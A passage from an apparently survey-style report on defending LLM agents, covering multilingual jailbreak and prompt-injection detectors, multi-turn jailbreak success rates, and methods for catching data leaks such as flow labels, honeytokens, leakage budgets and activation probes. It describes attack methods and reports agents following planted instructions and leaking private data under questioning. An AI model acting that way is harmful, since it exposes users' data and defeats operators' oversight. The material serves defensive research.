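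Atil and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognise unsafe answers, which is closer to monitoring. They trained them only on one model's answers to plain requests, yet the best classifiers caught 99% of the unsafe answers to one type of jailbreak and 89% to the other, with precision of 0.78 and 0.89 respectively. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best classifier's precision was only 0.55, probably partly because unsafe answers were rarer there. For one of the jailbreaks, the classifiers did relatively well in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili, so unsafe answers aren't necessarily hard to detect in languages where models give more of them.

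A model that can detect an attack can still follow its instructions. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on web pages with planted instructions. The models first classified the pages and then, in a separate test, used them in a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. This is a good reason to run a separate monitor even when the agent's own model can detect attacks.

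### What better translation does to an attack

Translation alone used to be an effective jailbreak. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, cite a 2023 result in which GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of harmful prompts in Kiswahili (Swahili). In May 2026 they reported that translation alone no longer worked well. They sent 47 machine-translated prompts to seven commercial models, and only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili).

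Multi-turn attacks worked much better. The researchers took 55 multi-turn jailbreaks people had written in English and sent machine translations of them to the models. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation with three of the models, adapting to the replies.

| Language | Success with fixed messages | Success with a native speaker | Difference in percentage points |
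|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 |

In their conclusion, Marx and Dunaiski give the increases as 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu. These figures match neither the percentage-point differences above nor the relative increases, which work out to 26.9% and 25.8%, so the results in the table are the ones to use.

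Marx and Dunaiski attribute the gains in isiXhosa and isiZulu to better translation. The machine-translated conversations in those languages give this some support, since they produced more nonsensical or unrelated answers. But success in English rose by 15.3 points without any translation, so a person's ability to adapt to the replies could account for the whole gain in isiXhosa and isiZulu. Individual skill also mattered a lot, with success rates ranging from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers and from 37% to 74% among the three isiXhosa speakers. Kiswahili had only one speaker. All the models have since been superseded, so the absolute rates are out of date.

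The finding is still a reason for caution about multilingual benchmarks, which researchers often build by machine-translating English test sets and keeping the English labels. If the translation garbles an attack so that it can do no harm, it is still labeled an attack, and a monitor that ignores it is scored as having missed one. These benchmarks can also overstate a monitor's performance, because machine translation tends to stay close to English phrasing. A monitor trained on English may catch a translated attack that it would miss if a native speaker had phrased it.

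Harmless prompts translated from English have a similar problem, because they lack the slang and local references that might cause false alarms in real use. Detection rates on machine-translated prompts could therefore be too high or too low, and finding out which requires prompts written by native speakers.

### Translating into English or comparing with English attacks

The simplest remedy is to translate every message into English and give the translation to an English monitor. The operator needs no new training data and can keep the threshold set on English text. Alanova and colleagues cite a study in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers at recognising toxic text, especially in low-resource languages. In preliminary tests by Atil and colleagues, however, GPT-4o as the judge labelled answers more accurately in the original language than in translation. Both findings may be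 right, since a small classifier can gain a lot from translation, while a large model that already reads the language mostly loses detail.

Translation is also least reliable in the languages where a monitor most needs it. Marx and Dunaiski translated their prompts into each language and back into English, then measured how much of the original wording survived. Afrikaans scored 0.67 and isiXhosa 0.48 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and gives a perfect match a score of 1. A monitor that relied on the same translation program to read isiXhosa would receive similarly damaged text. Giving the monitor both the original and the translation would preserve more of the evidence, but it would have more text to read.

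Alanova and colleagues avoid translation by using multilingual embeddings, which place sentences with similar meanings close together whatever their language. Their detector works in three steps.

1. The researchers collect 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and convert each one into an embedding. This fixed set is the codebook, $C$.
2. The software converts a new prompt $x$, in any language, into an embedding $f(x)$ with the same model.
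3. It finds the most similar entry in the codebook,

$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)^{\top} c,$$

and flags the prompt if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold. All embeddings have length one, so the product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions.

This needs no training and no access to the agent's model. The table shows recall using Google Translate and the embedding model BGE-M3, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

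| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| A second set of prompt injections | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

Changing the language lowers recall by at most about ten percentage points on any of these sets, while changing the dataset can lower it by almost ninety. The method does best on the second set, where attacks follow familiar templates that resemble entries in the codebook. Aegis 2.0 contains many kinds of unsafe request, and a harmful request in ordinary words may not resemble any jailbreak template. Language can't be the cause of the low recall on Aegis 2.0, because recall there is lowest in English. Two other embedding models also had recall below 8% on Aegis 2.0 in every language.

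Adding examples to the codebook has limited benefit because it can also increase false positives. Since $s(x)$ is a maximum, a new entry can raise the score of any prompt, including a harmless one, but never lower it. Using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised recall on Arabic attacks in the first test set from 66% to 83%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 27% to 46%.

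The paper also reports that the detector prevented 96% of successful jailbreaks on the first test set. That figure is hard to reconcile with a setting that catches about a quarter of the attacks. It probably comes from a looser threshold, perhaps like the one in the earlier table, where the detector flagged 80% of harmless English prompts. The codebook is therefore useful as a low-compute first check for known templates, but a company would need another monitor for other attacks.

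### Training a few languages to cover many

A trained classifier can learn more than how closely an input resembles known examples, but nobody has labelled attacks in every language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard model on 13 languages and designed it to cover 100. They chose the 13 by measuring which languages a multilingual encoder, XLM-R, represents similarly.

The researchers translated one set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages, ran each translation through XLM-R, and averaged the results to get one vector per language. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the vectors into eight groups and picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group. They translated about 30,000 English training examples into those languages and trained XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe. If XLM-R represents Galician and Spanish similarly, training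 it on Spanish attacks should also help it detect Galician ones.

The larger of the two CREST models has about 0.5 billion parameters. Bansal and Mishra report that CREST beats guard models of similar size and is competitive with models at least five times as large. It needs so little compute that it can check every message, even on a phone. But Bansal and Mishra machine-translated both the training data and the non-English test sets, so some of the transfer between languages may come from the shared style of translated English.

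The labels "high-resource" and "low-resource" also vary between papers. Swahili is one of CREST's high-resource training languages, but Atil and colleagues, as well as Marx and Dunaiski, class it as low-resource. A good average score on "low-resource languages" may therefore cover very different languages in different papers.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, translated their prompts more carefully. They started with about equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts in English. A language model wrote three translations of each prompt in each of ten low-resource languages, then translated them back. The researchers discarded any translation whose meaning had changed. They also checked that translated harmless prompts produced similar answers and that translated jailbreaks still worked. The final dataset, including English, had 2,232 harmless prompts but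 only 1,239 jailbreaks, which suggests that many attacks stopped working in translation.

Their detector, MLJailDe, learns to represent prompts in a way that ignores language. During training, it turns each prompt $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of 128 numbers, scaled to length one, and tries to minimise

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^{\top} z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(z_i^{\top} z_j/\tau)},$$

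where $P(i)$ contains the other prompts in the training batch with the same label, whatever their language. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the closest prompts dominate. The loss falls when a Bengali jailbreak moves closer to an English one and further from harmless Bengali prompts. A second loss trains the detector to predict the label and gives extra weight to jailbreaks because there are fewer of them.

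Jiang and colleagues say the detector learns "intention", but the only training labels are jailbreak and harmless, so the loss also pulls together jailbreaks with quite different goals.

MLJailDe had an F1 score of 0.985 and averaged 0.971 on languages absent from its training. These are excellent results, but the test used only 60 distinct prompts, 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless ones, which the researchers translated into every language and checked by hand. With 30 harmless prompts per language, one false alarm means a false-positive rate of 3.3%, so the test can't establish whether the detector would meet a 1% limit.

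The underlying encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, was also trained mainly on English text, so the detector's success in Burmese or Malayalam is surprising. It would be worth checking whether the detector partly relies on features that survive translation, such as a prompt's length.

### Guard models that explain their verdicts

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in three steps to build MrGuard, a guard model meant to reason about a prompt before labelling it.

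1. GPT-4o-mini writes an explanation for each labelled English prompt. It also translates some prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and explains those in both English and the target language. The researchers drop a translation if GPT-4o-mini no longer agrees with its label.
2. MrGuard learns to reproduce the explanations and labels.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewards MrGuard for correct verdicts, a proper format and explanations that support the verdict. The training prompts become harder in three stages, as GPT-4o-mini adds slang and references to local places or food. A prompt counts as harder if its translation back into English is less similar to the original. In the later stages, MrGuard also earns a reward for explaining itself in the prompt's own language.

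On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text, MrGuard scored an F1 of 0.91 in its training languages and 0.87 in unseen ones. GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard model trained only on English, scored 0.78 and 0.61 on the same two groups. Without the reinforcement learning step, MrGuard's average fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues say native speakers wrote or annotated the test sets, which makes this better evidence than a machine-translated benchmark would give.

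MrGuard's F1 score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 when the researchers mixed languages by surrounding harmful prompts with harmless text in low-resource languages. The test used MultiJail, which Marx and Dunaiski describe as containing only harmful prompts. Unless the researchers added harmless prompts, the score depends only on recall, and a guard model that flagged everything would have scored 1. The main results also don't include recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so an operator can't compare MrGuard directly with the codebook detector.

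MrGuard's explanations could help reviewers check its labels on prompts in languages they don't read, but the reward for matching the prompt's language makes it explain a Hindi prompt in Hindi. Without that reward, it wrote mostly in English and was slightly more accurate on two of three test sets. An operator whose reviewers work in English might prefer that version.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers more languages than CREST. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it supports 119 languages and dialects and comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One version reads a complete prompt or answer and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe, so operators can choose whether to block controversial text. Another version scores each token of an answer as the agent's model generates it, so operators can stop an unsafe answer before it is finished.

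Wide language coverage doesn't help much if the guard model isn't designed to detect the type of attack being used. Qwen3Guard has no category for prompt injection and did poorly on it in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, so support for Telugu would do little to help it recognise a planted instruction in that language.

### Injections found on real web pages

BrowseSafe++ has the most realistic data on which languages attackers use against agents. Chen and colleagues built it from 38,675 pairs of web pages, each a page with a planted instruction and a copy without it. In 32,187 of the pairs, the instruction came from a live website that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the instruction unchanged and rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy.

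In 24.4% of the pairs, the instruction and the page share no language, and usually the instruction is in English on a page in another language. The matched copies prevent a detector from succeeding merely by recognising suspicious topics or websites, but it could still learn to flag an English paragraph on a Thai page, since the harmless copy lacks that paragraph. Such a detector could raise false alarms on the many legitimate pages that mix languages.

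The paper reports how many of the test set's 9,175 planted instructions contain each language, but not the detection rate for each. About 91% contain English. Only 16 contain Arabic and four contain Hindi, which is too few for a meaningful rate, and none contain Bengali or Swahili, so no rate could be calculated for those two.

The collection method may also have missed non-English attacks. Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with a classifier and a set of text patterns, then kept only those that received at least four "injection" verdicts out of six from three leading models. If those models recognise English injections more easily, the benchmark contains too few non-English ones, and those it does contain are relatively easy to detect.

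The results by page view are much more complete. An agent may read a page as HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the structured description that screen readers use) or a screenshot. The table gives F1 scores, with false-positive rates in brackets.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 (1.4%) | 0.933 (7.4%) | 0.930 (5.8%) | 0.933 (6.1%) |
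| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 (14.3%) | 0.913 (15.1%) | 0.916 (13.8%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 (4.0%) | 0.849 (3.8%) | 0.844 (4.8%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.800 (45.9%) | 0.795 (33.3%) | 0.832 (26.4%) | 0.787 (28.1%) |

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, which Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 of the pairs. The other models received only written instructions, so BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on similar attacks. With a stricter threshold that held false positives to about 1%, its recall works out to roughly 97% on HTML and 83% to 84% on Markdown and the accessibility tree. An operator should therefore test a detector on the same view of the page that the agent reads.

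Different views also expose different attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 74% of attacks in its best single view and 88% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. That rule would also add false alarms. All these rates are for fixed attacks, which are easier to catch than the ones Chen and colleagues had a model revise after each failure.

### Where languages, turns and tools meet

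Very little of this evidence concerns an agent that uses tools over several turns and in several languages. CREST, MLJailDe, MrGuard and the codebook all judge single pieces of text. Marx and Dunaiski studied conversations, but each conversation was in one language, and the models had no tools or monitor. Chen and colleagues gave agents tools and pages in many languages, but their detectors checked one page at a time. SpecGuard, the rule-based monitor for conversations, caught nearly all attacks in Chinese and English, but its fixed text patterns would presumably need rewriting for each new language.

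Monitors that watch actions may be less affected by a change of language, because much of their input stays the same. In the office example, the stranger's email could be in Zulu, but the agent would still open the same salary file and send it to the same outside address. The monitor would need to interpret only the employee's request and the tool call. This argument is weaker when the employee is the attacker and writes in Zulu, and none of these multilingual studies tested it. A company could test it by having native speakers rewrite the messages and planted text in its existing test traces in other languages, leaving the tool calls unchanged, and comparing how often each monitor raises an alarm.

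## Detecting leaks of sensitive data

In the office example, the harm is done once the salary file reaches the stranger, no matter what language the planted email used. A monitor could therefore track the data and pay less attention to how the attack began. It would first need a definition of a leak, which is hard to give because the same file may legitimately go to the company's payroll firm every month.

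### One fact, two recipients

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has epilepsy. The practice's agent may put the diagnosis in a referral to a neurologist, but putting it in a letter to her employer would leak her medical data. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it, and patients confide in doctors so that the doctors can treat them. Applying the theory requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which the person shared it.

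A filter that searches for names and numbers has access to almost none of these facts. It would block the referral, which has to contain the patient's name and date of birth, but allow a note telling the patient's manager that the new analyst can't drive for a while after her seizure, because the note contains no name or identity number. Adding more patterns wouldn't help, because the diagnosis reads the same in the referral and the note.

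Agents can break norms for sharing information even when nobody attacks them. *AgentCIScope* (2026) describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that did so when someone in human resources asked it to send a candidate update based on Gmail messages and Google Docs files.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two cooperating agents reveal personal information inappropriately. The researchers gave each agent a task, such as negotiating with a landlord, and the profile of an invented person with 147 personal attributes on average. A language model listed the attributes revealed in the conversation, and labels from GPT-5 determined which were inappropriate to share. Because people disagree about privacy, GPT-5 labelled each attribute from the standpoint of three types of people, from strict to unconcerned, and the researchers used a weighted combination of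 the labels.

After six turns, agents built on Qwen3 4B Instruct had revealed 4.7% of the attributes they should have withheld, compared with 0.8% for agents built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama agents leaked less partly because they shared less overall, including only 24.5% of what the task required, compared with 45.6% for the Qwen agents. Leakage was up to three times as high after six turns as after one. These figures include only attributes that an agent stated in full, not partial disclosures.

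### How much agents reveal under questioning

An attacker who asks follow-up questions can extract much more sensitive data than one who asks a single question. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, built an audit called CMPL, in which a simulated questioner tries to obtain one protected fact. The agent has a person's profile, a task such as answering an insurer's questions about a claim, and instructions on which items it may reveal. After each answer, the questioner revises its approach and writes the next question. One version of the questioner follows a plan with several sub-goals, while the other chooses only its next move. Neither version can see the profile. A conversation can last 100 turns.

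The audit counts two forms of leakage. For explicit leakage, a language model that is given the protected fact judges whether the conversation so far clearly states or entails it. For implicit leakage, another model guesses the fact 20 times from resampled versions of the conversation, and the audit counts a leak if the same guess comes up often enough and is correct. In one conversation, the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred that the patient had depression.

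With Qwen 2.5 32B in every role, the two versions of the questioner obtained a patient's family medical history in 65% and 75% of conversations, compared with 55% for an earlier multi-turn attack and 15% for repeated single questions. When the agent was scheduling an interview and had to protect a candidate's calendar, the new questioners learned about other job interviews in 55% of cases and about confidential meetings in 35% to 45%, while both older attacks failed every time. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the questioner instead of Llama 3.1 8B raised success on family history from 55% to 90%. Each rate comes from only 20 people's profiles, and newer agents may resist better.

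People checked the judge of explicit leakage and found it accurate. In the family-history tests, it raised no false alarms. It missed one leak in each set of 20 conversations because the agent had also mentioned hypothetical conditions, which made the disclosure too uncertain for the judge to count as a leak.

The measure of implicit leakage is less convincing. The questioner identified mental health conditions in 60% to 70% of cases, but also guessed a condition for every patient who had none, often after general talk about depression or anxiety. The same talk would lead to a correct guess when the patient did have depression, so some of the counted leaks may have been lucky guesses.

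In Das and colleagues' work, harmless questioners finished in two to five turns, while most successful attacks took ten to twenty. An insurance check that runs to fifteen turns would therefore be worth reviewing, although a company would need to know how long its own routine conversations last.

ConVerse (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests agents that deal with a service provider on a user's behalf. Its 864 attacks cover travel, real estate and insurance. Of these, 611 are attempts to obtain private data and 253 are attempts to get the agent to do something harmful, such as cancelling the user's appointments. The provider's agent works on the real task while making requests that sound relevant to it. The table gives results for the privacy attacks in the travel domain.

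| Model behind the user's agent | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. Sharma and colleagues make the stronger claim that the link between usefulness and leakage is a structural feature of current agents. The table supports only the first claim. Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much of the plan as GPT-5 but leaked in far fewer cases, so a useful agent doesn't have to leak as much as GPT-5 did. Newer models have since replaced all seven models in the table.

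GPT-5 acted as the judge, checking whether the agent's messages contained passages that the researchers had marked as private in advance. This is easier than deciding from scratch what is private. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's privacy verdicts and found no errors. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found similar leak rates except for agents built on GPT-5, where it found leaks in 81.6% of attacks, compared with the 88.5% found by the GPT-5 judge.

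The benchmark also separates data by how closely they relate to the task. A house buyer's emails might mention that her parents visit every month from Vancouver, but an estate agent needs to know only that she wants a guest room. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away this kind of unnecessary detail in more than 90% of the real-estate and insurance attacks that sought it. It leaked data unrelated to the task in 72% of real-estate attacks and 58% of insurance attacks. In the guest-room case, a monitor that can only allow or block a message must either leak the detail about the parents or withhold what the estate agent needs, so rewriting the message would be better.

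Instructions to protect privacy reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67% to 44%, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28% to 17%. Many attacks still succeeded, and a separate monitor could catch some of these.

### Filters on outgoing text

Sensitive data can leak in an altered form. Encoding replaces the original characters with others that a program can convert back. A paraphrase might say that the finance director earns slightly more than twice what her deputy does. Someone can also infer protected data from unprotected data, as when an employee subtracts one department's pay total from another. The main detection methods handle these cases very differently.

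| Method | Encoding | Paraphrase | Inference from partial facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern or exact-match filter | Misses the data unless it decodes them first | Misses most cases | Misses it |
| Check on the destination | No effect | No effect | Misses it if the recipient may have each fact |
| Labels on data | No effect if the label survives | No effect if the label survives | Catches it only if the partial facts carry a label |
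| Honeytoken | Misses the token unless it decodes it first | Cannot disguise a random key, but can disguise a fake record | Misses it |
| Leakage budget | Counts it if the estimate is good | Counts it if the estimate is good | Counts it if the estimate is good |

A pattern filter searches for text that looks like sensitive data, such as a sixteen-digit number that passes the checksum used for payment cards. An exact-match filter compares outgoing text with a stored list of secrets or passages from protected files. Both are fast, and a reviewer can see immediately what triggered an alarm. They work best on keys and account numbers that an agent copies unchanged.

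*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) explains that filters that check messages for known secrets can miss information hidden in the form of a harmless-looking message. Decoding common formats before searching helps with ordinary encodings, but no list can cover every format.

Companies already use these filters in data loss prevention (DLP) products, which monitor email, devices and cloud storage. In a survey of 433 IT and security professionals reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), only 16% of those who had experienced data loss said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. According to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, companies caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left.

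DLP tools probably block more than 16% of all attempted leaks. The figure covers only respondents' most significant incidents, and a blocked leak does little damage, so respondents would rarely choose one. The survey also covers every type of data loss, most of which may have nothing to do with agents, and its sponsor, Jazz, sells a product meant to replace conventional DLP. Even so, the figure gives some reason to doubt that such tools can be relied on to stop serious leaks.

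The survey's other results help explain why companies don't make the filters stricter. *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 54% of respondents were dealing with mostly false alerts, and that 54% had softened enforcement in some way. Only 22% strictly blocked generative AI channels, although 48% ranked generative AI as the biggest risk. The Alliance found that just 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their staff had sent to generative AI tools.

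### Checking the destination

An agent can leak data through a tool call without including it in any reply, as happened with the salary file. *Silent Egress* (2026) therefore uses network traffic to decide whether an agent has leaked data. A monitor can act earlier by checking where each call would send data, including any web address the agent is about to open.

The simplest check compares the destination of outgoing data with a list of approved destinations. Because it ignores the content, it would stop an agent from emailing a salary file to a stranger even if the agent had encoded the file. But it would also block a first email to a new customer, and it would allow the agent to send medical records to an approved payroll firm that shouldn't receive them.

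A better rule considers the data and the recipients together. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a "permitted flow" policy, which allows a tool call to send data out only if every recipient may read them. If the agent composes a message $y$ from the items $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the software can calculate who may read it as

$$\text{readers}(y) = \text{readers}(x_1) \cap \dots \cap \text{readers}(x_n),$$

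and allow the call only if all its recipients are in that set. Suppose human resources and the payroll firm may read the salary file, while human resources and the purchasing team may read a supplier review. Only human resources may then read a message that draws on both.

This rule can enforce a simple form of contextual integrity, in which each type of data has its own list of proper recipients. This form doesn't consider why the data is shared. A neurologist may receive the employee's diagnosis to treat her, but shouldn't receive it as the organiser of a charity dinner. The rule also requires the software to track which items went into $y$, which is difficult with a language model.

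### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older computer-security method for tracking data. It labels data at their source, passes the label on to anything computed from them, and checks the label wherever the data could leave. *SafeFlow* (2026), for example, has a rule that blocks flows from a secret or credential to an external send, even when the agent's step has an innocent explanation.

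Software can follow each variable through an ordinary program, but any part of a language model's context might influence any part of its output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines the ideal rule, under which new text inherits a label if the labelled data causally contributed to it, and attaches a confidence score to each label. But nobody can reliably observe that contribution. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that the only safe assumption at present is that an output carries the labels of everything the model read.

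The resulting problem is called label explosion. Once the office assistant has opened the salary file, every later message carries the salary label, even a reply to a customer about opening hours. The monitor would then have to block nearly everything or ignore the labels.

One remedy is to divide the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the sensitive or untrusted text and has no tools, while a planning model decides which tools to call without reading that text. Labels then stay attached to particular values instead of spreading through the planner's whole context. *SPA* (2026) uses this design and applies the restrictions of all the quarantined model's inputs to its output. Its software checks every tool's arguments against that tool's policy. An action also inherits the label of any condition it depends on. If the agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds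 some amount, sending the email reveals something about the budget regardless of what the email contains, so the budget's restrictions apply to the email.

Another remedy is to make labels less absolute. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each protected input. It also discusses declassification, a controlled exception that permits a specified release. For instance, a company might let the assistant publish the average salary but not individual salaries. Someone still has to decide which releases are safe, and most people would have thought the two department totals were safe.

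Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested labels against attackers who question a personal agent. They argue that an agent can't reliably enforce privacy through its own judgement, because an attacker writes part of the text it relies on. Their evidence is an earlier defence that gave the agent a detailed procedure for checking identity and consent. It let through 1.9% to 3.0% of protected items under the attacks its designers had studied, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks.

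Their alternative, FlowSeal, labels records by origin and owner. Software outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares data, so it checks a change to a shared document as closely as an email. Fixed rules classify the destination and track the labels. When the rules can't determine whether a proposed output discloses a protected record, a separate language model compares the output with the record without reading the conversation.

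Across eight attacks, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, slightly less than the 75.9% it completed under the best of the other defences. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage under one attack was 34.7% with a competing defence and zero with this one.

The study excludes prompt injection, so it doesn't cover the office attack, although a mandatory check at the mail tool should help there too. The model that compares outputs with records can still make mistakes, especially when a paraphrase is vague or the output supports an inference that neither document states.

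### Planting false secrets

A honeytoken is a fake credential or record that no legitimate task requires. The company could add an invented employee to the salary file and search all outgoing messages and tool arguments for that name. A match is strong evidence of a leak, and false alarms should be very rare. The method is good at detecting theft of the whole file, since the fake record is copied with the real ones, but it would miss a leak of one colleague's salary.

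Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, generate fake credentials to place among real ones. If an agent's context contains $m$ real credentials and $k$ fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random, the probability of detection is

$$P(\text{detect}) = \frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that the monitor misses a honeytoken that has leaked. With two real credentials, eight fakes and a miss rate of 1%, the probability is about 79%. If something in the context reveals which key the database accepts, the attacker can avoid the fakes and the probability falls to zero.

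The fakes therefore have to look real. Chauhan and Revankar count how often characters follow one another in real credentials of each format, add random noise to the counts, and generate new strings from them. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one real credential can affect the generator. This protects the real credentials used in training, but it doesn't ensure that attackers can't recognise the fakes. The researchers tested that separately with statistical checks and a trained classifier.

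Conformal calibration sets the detector's threshold using the scores of outputs already known to be harmless. With 1,000 such outputs and a target of 1% false alarms, for example, the threshold would be at about the tenth-highest score. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only if future harmless outputs resemble those used for calibration. On a small set of scenarios, the calibrated detector had 100% precision and recall, and it caught 99% of leaks of a single honeytoken.

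### A budget for many small leaks

An attacker can also extract a secret in pieces too small to trigger any single alarm. *CAMP* (2026) addresses the same problem with personal data, which can build up over a conversation even when no message is revealing by itself. A leakage budget limits the total. In the ideal form that Chauhan and Revankar describe, the monitor would ensure that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Y_t;\, C \mid Y_{<t}, X_{\leq t}) \leq B,$$

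where $C$ is the secret, $Y_t$ is the agent's reply at turn $t$, $Y_{<t}$ is its earlier replies and $X_{\leq t}$ is the user's messages so far. The term $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which a reply reduces uncertainty about the secret, given the conversation so far. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

Suppose the secret is a random 128-bit key and each reply reveals 8 bits of it. The operator has set one alarm for any single reply that reveals 20 bits and another for when the replies together reveal 40. These numbers are illustrative.

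| Reply | Bits in this reply | Alarm at 20 bits per reply | Running total | Alarm at 40 bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | No | 8 | No |
| 2 | 8 | No | 16 | No |
| 3 | 8 | No | 24 | No |
| 4 | 8 | No | 32 | No |
| 5 | 8 | No | 40 | Yes |

The per-reply alarm would never go off, and the attacker would have the whole key after 16 replies. The running total would stop the conversation at the fifth reply, with 88 bits still unknown. That leaves about $3 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, far too many to try.

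The same budget would be useless for protecting the employee's diagnosis. Whether she has epilepsy is a yes-or-no fact, which contains at most one bit of information, and a salary with 64 possible values contains at most six. A budget has to be smaller than the secret it protects, so for very small secrets it effectively bans saying anything relevant.

The worked example gave the number of bits. Measuring it in ordinary prose is much harder, because the information in a reply depends on what else the agent might have written. A monitor would need to know how likely the same reply would have been for every possible secret and every way of phrasing the answer. For example, if the agent declines to discuss one employee's health after answering freely about everyone else's, the refusal is informative even though it contains no medical facts.

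The amount of information a reply leaks also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has depression, and raises this to 80% after reading in a reply that she takes sertraline. The reply has provided $\log_2(0.8/0.1) = 3$ bits of evidence for that diagnosis. Someone who has never heard of the drug learns much less about the diagnosis, and someone who already knew the diagnosis learns nothing new about it.

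Chauhan and Revankar instead estimate the leaked information by training a model, called a critic, to pick out the true secret from among 16 decoys, using the agent's reply and the conversation so far. The better the critic does, the more the reply probably reveals. This method, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the true information and can't assign more than $\log_2 17 \approx 4.09$ bits to a turn. A strict budget would need an upper bound, since an underestimate lets the attacker continue.

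In the worked example, the ceiling would limit the critic to recording 4.09 of the 8 bits in each reply, so the running total couldn't reach the 40-bit budget before the tenth reply. By then the attacker would have 80 bits of the key. Small overestimates also add up. If the critic wrongly attributed 0.2 bits to every harmless reply, a conversation with 200 replies would use up the whole budget.

### Reading the model before it answers

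Chauhan and Revankar combined their honeytokens and leakage score with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text). The probe is designed to detect that the model is drawing on a credential before the model writes anything. A filter can only examine what the agent writes, and the agent may already have encoded the secret by then.

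The probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the sensitive data and any instruction from an attacker. In these models, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a password comes before an attacker's instruction, the activations at the password are therefore the same whether or not the instruction follows.

It takes activations from roughly the last quarter of the model's layers and compares them with a baseline from 500 harmless prompts. For layer $\ell$, the deviation is

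$$d_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(z_{\ell j} - \mu_{\ell j})^2}{\sigma_{\ell j}^2 + \lambda}},$$

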